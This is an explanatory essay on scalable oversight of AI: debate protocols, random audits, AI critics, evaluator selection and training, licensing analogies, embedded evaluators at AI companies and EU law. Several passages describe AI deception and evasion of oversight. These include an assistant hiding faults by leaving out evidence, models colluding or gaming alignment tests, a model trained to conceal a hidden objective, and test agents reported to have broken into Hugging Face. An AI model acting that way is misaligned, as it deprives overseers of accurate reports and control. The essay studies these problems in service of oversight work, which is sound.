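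Suppose that answering a question takes m simple steps, each of which combines two bits into one. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The other, Bob, points to a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(m) bits because that is enough to pick out one of m steps, and then reads the step's two inputs and its result. The total is

log₂(m) + 3

or 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong too, and Bob can point to it. If all her steps are right, he has nothing to point to.

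The paper's main theorem extends this to much harder problems. It covers every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, even if the solution takes an astronomical number of steps. The computer may also use a list of hints prepared for each input length. Computer scientists call this class PSPACE/poly. According to the theorem, these are exactly the problems for which the judge needs to read only on the order of log₂(n) bits, where n is the length of the input.

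The proof uses an earlier result about long computations. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through, and Bob picks the half that he says contains an error. They repeat this until one step is left, so a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes 100 rounds. Checking the record of those rounds is a much shorter computation, so Alice can write it out and Bob can again point to a single step.

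A judge also can't make do with many fewer bits. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the bits already read, could reach fewer than 2ᵏ positions across all possible inputs. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit input, k must be at least log₂(n), which is about 20 for a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quote this figure as roughly what a judge would need whatever the problem's complexity, but by their own formula a longer check requires a few more bits.

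The theorem assumes that the debaters can compute anything, so Bob always finds the error. It also assumes that the judge follows a fixed procedure, known to both debaters, and never makes a mistake. The paper does not establish what happens when the debaters have limited ability, when they can't inspect the judge's reasoning, or when they are real language models.

A judge who makes mistakes may lose much of the benefit of checking only one step. Suppose Alice's honest argument has 20 steps and the judge would wrongly reject 5% of such steps. If the judge had to approve every step, Alice would win only 36% of the time. If the judge sees only the step Bob picks and the mistakes are momentary slips, Alice wins 95% of the time. But if the mistakes are fixed blind spots and Bob knows them, he can win whenever any of the 20 steps falls into one, and Alice again wins only 36% of the time.

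### When nobody can find the faulty step

Bob may know that an argument contains an error but be unable to point to it. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits a question so that one part must be wrong but neither side can tell which. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. To find out which, he would have to find a factor, which could take far too long. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range that contains none.

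Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover–estimator debate for this problem. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each claim is true. Alice, the prover, picks a claim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They then repeat this with smaller parts of that claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. Alice's score rises by the size of Bob's error if she was right about the direction and falls by the same amount if she was wrong.

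Say Alice makes 100 claims, of which one is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true and says her overall conclusion is false. If Alice picks a claim and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. On average she gains nothing, so obfuscation doesn't help her.

The paper proves that an honest Bob can, on average, hold his own against Alice with not much more computing power than she has. But the bound on that computing power contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims Alice makes at each stage. The factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the general guarantee is useful only for arguments that split into a few claims at a time.

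An honest Alice also needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion stays likely to be right even if there are small doubts about its parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all 20 of its claims, ρ = 20, so a 5% doubt about each claim can add up to certainty that the conclusion is wrong. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be flawed to overturn it, so ρ = 4. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. An earlier version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability.

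*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with random sampling. Bob can win outright by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to single errors. Otherwise he picks one of her claims at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her when most of the 99 do not, she must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, and a random pick finds one of those at least a quarter of the time. If she claims only 50, a single false one may be enough to mislead, and a random pick would find it 2% of the time.

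In general, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ at each stage. With ρ = 4 and three stages, that is at least 1 in 64 per run of the debate, so about 190 runs would catch a lie at least 95% of the time. Each run ends in one human verdict, whereas checking every claim would take about 970,000 verdicts if there were 99 claims at every stage. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it relies only on people's verdicts, without any information about how they reach them.

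The human verdicts must be very accurate for this to work. If Alice is honest, a judge who wrongly rejects 5% of true claims would raise nine or ten false alarms in 190 runs. If she hides her lies as well as possible, the same judge would catch about three lies and raise about nine false alarms. The judges would need a false-alarm rate well below 1 in 64, or someone would have to recheck each objection. Rechecking a dozen objections takes little work, but it won't help if the second judge makes the same mistake as the first.

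### Auditing a random sample

Overseers can also check a random sample of outputs, regardless of how the work is structured, and use the share that are faulty to estimate the overall fault rate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai et al., 2026) simulated such audits on exam questions with known answers, grouping GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and sampling from every group. The model's true accuracy was 80.5%. With 200 checks, the estimate was typically off by 2.5 percentage points if larger groups got more checks, and by 4.6 points if every group got the same number. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so grouping by confidence helps only slightly and can make the estimate less accurate.

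If a second AI system checked everything and people only measured its error rate, this would take fewer human checks than a plain random audit for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on the text questions, and for no pairs on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it this way would take four times as many human checks as a random audit. When most answers are right, a judge that accepts nearly all of them will usually be correct, but its verdicts give little information about which answers are wrong.

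The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, would save about 31% of the human checks. Once Choi and colleagues added the price of running the AI judge, a pair saved money only if each human check cost more than a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 across the six pairs. These estimates are optimistic because they leave out the cost of finding enough right and wrong answers to measure the judge.

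Human auditors' mistakes greatly increase the number of outputs they must check. Suppose a system's fault rate doubles from 1% to 2%. The table shows how many outputs an auditor would have to check before the change, and again after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

| Auditor | Bad outputs flagged | Good outputs flagged | Share flagged, before and after | Outputs to check each time |
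|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1.0% → 2.0% | 2,300 |
| More discerning | 90% | 10% | 10.8% → 11.6% | 24,000 |
| Less discerning | 80% | 20% | 20.6% → 21.2% | 72,000 |

A course that turned the less discerning auditor into the more discerning one would cut the work by two-thirds. But no amount of training would make random audits good at finding very rare faults, because most samples won't include any. If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of including one.

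### Critics that direct a person's attention

An AI critic can check all of the work and show people which parts to review. Jain and colleagues had an AI fact-checker search the web, quote evidence and reach a verdict on each sentence in their study. They ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. Its verdicts were correct for 87.7% of the sentences. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was correct 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people's majority votes. Using people's votes for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

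The researchers then tried nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing them only the search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict produced no clear overall gain, because it helped people when the AI was right but misled them when the AI was wrong. Bridgers (2024) had described this problem in *Scalable Oversight*, an earlier talk about the project.

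Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with majority votes from people who saw only the evidence. People removed about 29% of the AI's errors while looking at 15% of the sentences, although several people had to look at each of those sentences. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain on new ones may be smaller.

Shi and colleagues' results are less encouraging. On 12.7% of the questions, people working without help were right and Claude Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But the many rules the researchers tried for choosing between human and AI answers did on average 0.3 points worse than the better source alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a gain of only 0.4 points over AI alone.

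Such rules work only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The kind of help also mattered. When people saw Sonnet's three best answers in random order, they were right on 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% without help.

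### Can overseers trust the assistant?

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue in a forum post that people and AI systems have different strengths, so combining their judgements should give better oversight than either alone. Shi and colleagues' data support part of this. People's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while Sonnet's errors correlated with Gemini's at 0.60. A person is therefore more likely than a second model to catch the first model's errors.

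One commenter on the post objected that a capable enough AI system could predict what a human committee would say about a proposal, so the committee would never have to meet. Bridgers and colleagues replied that people would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate. They added that capable systems might learn to deceive and collude, and might behave differently in use than in training.

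If so, overseers can't simply trust an AI assistant either. An assistant that shows people evidence instead of verdicts still selects that evidence, so it can hide a fault by leaving out the passage that reveals it, without stating anything false.

Randomly checking outputs the assistant has passed offers some protection. If it has passed 10,000 outputs and 100 of them are faulty, a sample of 300 will include at least one faulty output about 95% of the time. If only one is faulty, the sample will include it 3% of the time. The auditors must also be able to recognise the fault without the assistant's help, so the team needs to keep practising that skill.

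### Stretching a small supply of expert feedback

For some work, only a few experts can give good feedback. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much training this limited feedback can support. They trained an AI grader to imitate an expert, then trained a model to score well with the grader. To keep the model from exploiting the grader's weaknesses, they periodically updated the grader using the expert's comments on new samples of the model's work.

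In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment. Training the grader on the expert's written reports produced the full improvement with a tenth of the feedback needed when training directly on the expert's scores. In the other task, a small model wrote short stories. A third of the feedback produced the full improvement, and as little as a twentieth produced about 80% of it. Written comments mattered because the model quickly learned to exploit a grader trained only on the expert's scores.

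A larger Claude model played the expert in both tasks, so the experiment shows how much work consistent feedback from a tireless expert can cover, but not how well people would do in that role. A tenth of the feedback is also still a lot. The lightest version of the training for research plans began with 3,000 expert reports, which would take a person 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

### Where training is worth most

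It is worth paying to train the expert who works these 1,000 hours. A ten-hour course would add only 1% to the expert's time, and because the grader learns to imitate the expert, any mistake the course corrects could otherwise affect every score the grader gives. A bias that the course fails to correct is more harmful for the same reason.

Elsewhere, training should concentrate on mistakes that many judges share, since extra judges can't correct them. A training team could give all its judges the same questions with known answers, find the questions most of them get wrong, and build lessons around those.

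Giving all judges the same course could also make their mistakes more alike. Suppose three judges each err 20% of the time, independently, so that their majority errs about 10% of the time. If a course cuts each judge's error rate to 12% but leaves all three making the same mistakes, the majority will err 12% of the time, so the panel will be less accurate even though each judge has improved. Trainers should therefore measure the accuracy of panels as well as individuals, and might teach different members different ways of checking.

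When many verdicts must all be right, training helps most when people are already accurate. Halving a 5% error rate raises the chance of getting all 20 of 20 verdicts right from 36% to 60%, while halving a 30% error rate raises it only from 0.1% to 4%. With less accurate judges, it makes more sense to look for an argument that still holds if a few verdicts are wrong.

Training can also change what help people need. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had practised by then, the raters' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them evidence on the difficult sentences no longer made a clear difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Practice may not explain all of the improvement, because the study had no comparison group without practice and weaker raters may have dropped out. Still, a team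 that trains its overseers should test its assistance again afterwards, since help that was useful to beginners may make trained overseers less accurate.

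## Selecting, training and keeping a body of expert evaluators

When a few human verdicts have to cover a large amount of AI work, it pays to be choosy about who gives them. A government or an AI company could test many applicants, train the best and employ them permanently as evaluators. Selection would bring the quickest gain. Suppose an entrance test has a correlation of r with skill at the actual job, and the programme accepts the top tenth of applicants. On a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the recruits' expected advantage at the job, in standard deviations, is

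1.75 × r

If r is 0.5, which is good for a hiring test, the recruits are 0.88 standard deviations better than the average applicant. That is more than three times the average benefit of debiasing courses. If r is 0.2, the advantage falls to 0.35.

Irving and Askell conjecture that debate works only for judges above some threshold. If so, a thousand judges below the threshold could not replace ten above it, which is another reason to prefer a small elite. A company can also share secrets more safely with a few people than with many.

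All this depends on r, which nobody has measured for AI oversight. The Good Judgment Project could promote its best forecasters with confidence because it had scored them against real events and they went on to answer more questions of the same kind.

### From entrance test to certificate

The most convincing entrance test would be a sample of the work. Applicants could judge AI outputs on several subjects, with known faults in some of the outputs. The programme could rank applicants by d′, so that objecting to everything would give them no advantage.

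The course could teach the few procedures supported by reasonable evidence. These include asking how large a sample is, starting an estimate from the rate of similar past cases, finding the step where two rival answers differ, and reading the text around a quotation. Teaching them might take a few dozen hours, but subject knowledge takes years, so the programme would have to recruit people who already have it. Instructors would also need a large stock of practice cases with known answers, and would have to leave some kinds of fault out of the course so that the final examination could test whether trainees can find faults they haven't practised on.

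That examination has to be long. Suppose the programme aims to certify people who catch 90% of faults and reject people who catch 80%. With 50 faulty outputs and a pass mark of 43, the better candidate fails 12% of the time and the weaker one passes 19% of the time. With 200 faulty outputs and a pass mark of 171, those error rates fall to about 2% and 3%. The examination also needs sound outputs to measure false alarms. If it includes 200 of those and each output takes 20 minutes, the examination takes each candidate 133 hours.

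Gaube and colleagues list motivation, knowledge and skills among the things an overseer needs. A high examination score would not show whether someone will stay motivated, because people are usually more motivated during an examination than nine months into a job.

### Certifying people where nobody knows the answer

An examiner can grade an evaluator's verdict on an AI output only by knowing whether the output was faulty. Evaluators matter most where nobody knows the answer, for example when a company asks whether a new model would work against its developers if it had the chance. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring this. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game those tests. Certifying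 evaluators on questions with known answers therefore relies on their skill transferring to questions nobody can yet answer, and the research on training gives little reason to take that for granted.

Planted errors solve part of the problem, because whoever plants an error knows it is there, however hard the subject is. The most relevant example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it, and to hide this aim. Four teams who knew nothing about the aim then had three days to investigate. Three teams found it. The fourth team did not, and it could only talk to the model, without access to its training data or internal workings. An examining body could use exercises like this as practical tests, though each one takes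 a team several days and yields a single result.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so examiners could reward an AI system for planting faults that evaluators miss. This would make the test more like the real job, but it would also produce a system skilled at deceiving evaluators, which the examiners would have to tightly control.

Tasks of graded difficulty are another partial answer. Suppose an evaluator's d′ is 2.4 on problems that take an expert an hour, 2.0 on four-hour problems and 1.6 on 16-hour ones. If d′ keeps falling by 0.4 with each fourfold increase, it will reach zero at about 4,100 hours, or two working years. An employer would then at least know which work the evaluator shouldn't sign off alone. But this estimate assumes a steady decline, and skill can drop abruptly, as it did for one of Russell and colleagues' expert readers when the articles came from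 a different model.

Evaluators could be scored on some questions whose answers become known only later. They could record a probability that a new theorem is true before a computer finishes checking the proof, or that a model will misbehave in a particular way during its first three months of use. Scores would accumulate slowly, and only for questions that somebody eventually settles.

When none of these methods applies, outsiders can still judge an evaluator's reasoning, as in peer review, unless the evidence is secret. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent.

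### Reactor operators and airline pilots

Regulators in other fields already license people to supervise complex, largely automated systems. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the operators of each nuclear reactor, and the Federal Aviation Administration licenses airline pilots. The table gives the standard rules, though many large airlines follow an approved alternative.

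| | Reactor operator | Airline captain |
|---|---|---|
| First qualification | Written examination and an operating test, partly in a simulator | Written and practical tests, usually after 1,500 hours of flying |
| Retesting | Operating test every year, written examination at least every two years | Proficiency check every year, with another check or simulator training in between |
| Recent practice | Five 12-hour or seven 8-hour shifts each quarter | Three take-offs and three landings every 90 days |

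A reactor operator's licence lasts six years. Candidates typically train for at least 18 months, using a simulator of their own plant's control room, and need 80% on the written examination. Roughly nine in ten pass the NRC's examination, but plants put forward only the candidates they think are ready, so the failure rate understates how many people fall short. Operators who fail a retest must stop licensed duties until they have retrained and passed. If more than a fifth of a plant's operators fail, NRC inspectors can treat that as a fault in the training programme.

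Simulators matter because the emergencies that make a licence necessary almost never happen at work. An overseer of a reliable AI system also rarely encounters faults, so planted ones could serve the same purpose as simulated emergencies. But a high pass rate can be misleading when candidates know what to expect. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with three kinds of abnormal event, such as an aerodynamic stall. When the events occurred as they do in routine training, the pilots responded well and with little variation. When the same events came as a surprise, their responses were slower and varied far more. An examination for AI evaluators would have the same flaw if candidates knew that half the outputs were faulty and what the faults usually look like.

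Evaluating AI differs from operating a reactor in several ways. Engineers understand how a reactor behaves, so an examiner can say what the operator should have done. A reactor also stays much the same between tests, whereas an AI developer may replace a model within months, and a simulator based on the old model would train evaluators to catch mistakes the new one may not make. Unlike a reactor, a model may also learn which faults its evaluators fail to notice. Finally, most AI evaluators can only write a report, whereas a reactor operator has the power to shut down the plant.

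It makes more sense to retest AI evaluators when the models change than on a fixed schedule. A short test whenever a developer releases a substantially different model would reveal a sudden drop in skill, which an annual exam could miss for most of a year.

### Skill that fades while AI does the work

Evaluators will use AI to do much of their checking, and this may weaken the abilities they were hired for. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this among 19 doctors at four Polish colonoscopy centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, when they used AI for only some patients, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies done without it.

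The drop was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The study was not a randomised trial, so the doctors' workload or mix of patients may have changed over the same months. It is surprising that such experienced doctors could lose a skill so quickly. They may instead have become less watchful because they were used to a machine highlighting growths for them. The result for the patient is the same, but a reminder might correct a lapse in attention, while a lost skill needs practice.

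AI can also prevent people from acquiring a skill. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete short tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill an overseer most needs. The assistant did not clearly save time. Some people who used it still did well on the quiz, mainly those who asked it to explain ideas or went back over the code it had written. But they chose to work that way, so they may have been keener to learn from the start.

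Pilots have faced the same problem for longer. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely flew manually. They had more trouble with the thinking that computers usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Evaluating AI depends almost entirely on thinking skills like these.

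A programme should therefore teach evaluators to do each kind of check without AI before letting them use it. It should also reserve some working time for unaided cases, much as the NRC requires a minimum number of shifts each quarter, and give part of every retest without assistance. In Poland, detection dropped within three months, so an evaluator who works unaided only at an annual test may not practise often enough.

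### The evaluators now inside AI companies

AI evaluators have no licence or standard examination yet, but something like a profession has begun to appear. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive information from their reports but cannot veto publication.

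OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Assessor | Main task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later the systems that monitor models |
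| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

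Access lets these people examine things that skill alone would not reveal from outside. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem arose long before any model was ready for release, so evaluators who saw only the finished product could not have caught it. At Anthropic, METR read a private version of the company's August risk report and other unpublished data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

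Evaluators' independence determines what they can tell everyone else. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove it just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers the assessors well chosen, but says it falls short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups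 seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Training would help evaluators work out what the evidence means. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates how much faster the company is now improving its models. The evaluators had extraordinary access, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both they and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their central estimate was 2 times the earlier rate, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Practice with base rates and scored probabilities is relevant to this kind of judgement, unlike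 placing more evaluators in the company's offices.

Anthropic says it looks for expertise in evaluators, including an understanding of how tests of AI models can go wrong. For now, a company or a reader has to infer that expertise from an evaluator's earlier work. METR's (2025) description of AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that METR staff contributed to, covers independence, access and transparency, but not expertise or repeatable tests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that both matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

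### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.

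These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The original date for many high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It is 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain products already covered by safety law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) summarises the other amendments, which include new prohibited uses. A separate provision of the Act covers general AI literacy, and the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) advises companies to keep proportionate records of what they do about it.

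The Act does not define how much competence is enough or set a syllabus, examination, pass mark or retest interval for overseers, so a hospital could in principle train someone for an afternoon and argue that this was sufficient. Knowing the subject may not be sufficient either. Banks (2026), in *Judges-in-the-loop?*, concludes that overseeing a court's AI system is too big a task for the judges who use it to handle alone. Article 26 also concerns organisations that use high-risk systems, so it would not license someone to inspect a new model inside an AI company.

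### Objections to an elite

Cost is the weakest of the usual objections. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 27.5 person-weeks. Four such assessments a year at each of five companies would take 550 person-weeks, or about 12 full-time people. Even if training, practice and retesting doubled that to 24, the salaries would be small by the industry's standards. Finding 24 suitable people is harder, because AI companies want to hire them too. Mowshowitz, for example, cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

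Capture is a more serious worry. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

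METR's published disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold is some evidence against capture. METR also took no payment from Anthropic for the work on research speed, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. But the disagreement was mild and came with a reassuring conclusion about catastrophic risk. We don't know whether the relationship would survive if the evaluators wanted to stop a profitable release.

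Secrecy makes this harder to judge from outside. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about research speed, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and did, but readers still can't tell whether someone else would have drawn the same conclusion from the evidence. The check that Cotra proposes for evaluators who have no answer key is therefore hardest to apply to the most important findings.

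Some remedies could be borrowed from bank regulation. US regulators move examiners between banks, and a senior examiner must usually wait a year before taking a job at a bank they examined. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Evaluators who rotate lose their familiarity with a company's systems, but that familiarity would have lost much of its value anyway when the models changed. Rotation can't do much about friendships in a field where most people know one another. If a government appointed the evaluators, paid them and let them delay a release, that would address more of Gyges's complaint, but the evaluators would then depend on politicians instead.

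The members of a small body are also likely to share blind spots, because they would come from the same few research groups, pass the same test and take the same course. An entrance test can make this worse by favouring people who think like whoever wrote it. The programme could counter this by using several different tests and reserving places for outsiders, such as fraud or accident investigators, who score slightly lower but miss different things. It could also send a sample of cases to a second, separately trained group and compare the verdicts.

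The last objection is that skill at finding faults doesn't entitle evaluators to decide which risks other people should bear. Suppose they conclude that a model has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident and would probably speed up medical research. A well-trained group might estimate both better than the public could, but its members' views on whether to go ahead would still reflect their own values, and people who choose to work in AI safety are not typical of the population. It would be better for evaluators to report the estimates and leave the decision to a regulator who answers to voters. Evaluators would still have to make some value judgments, because those who can run only a few investigations a year must choose which dangers are worth investigating.
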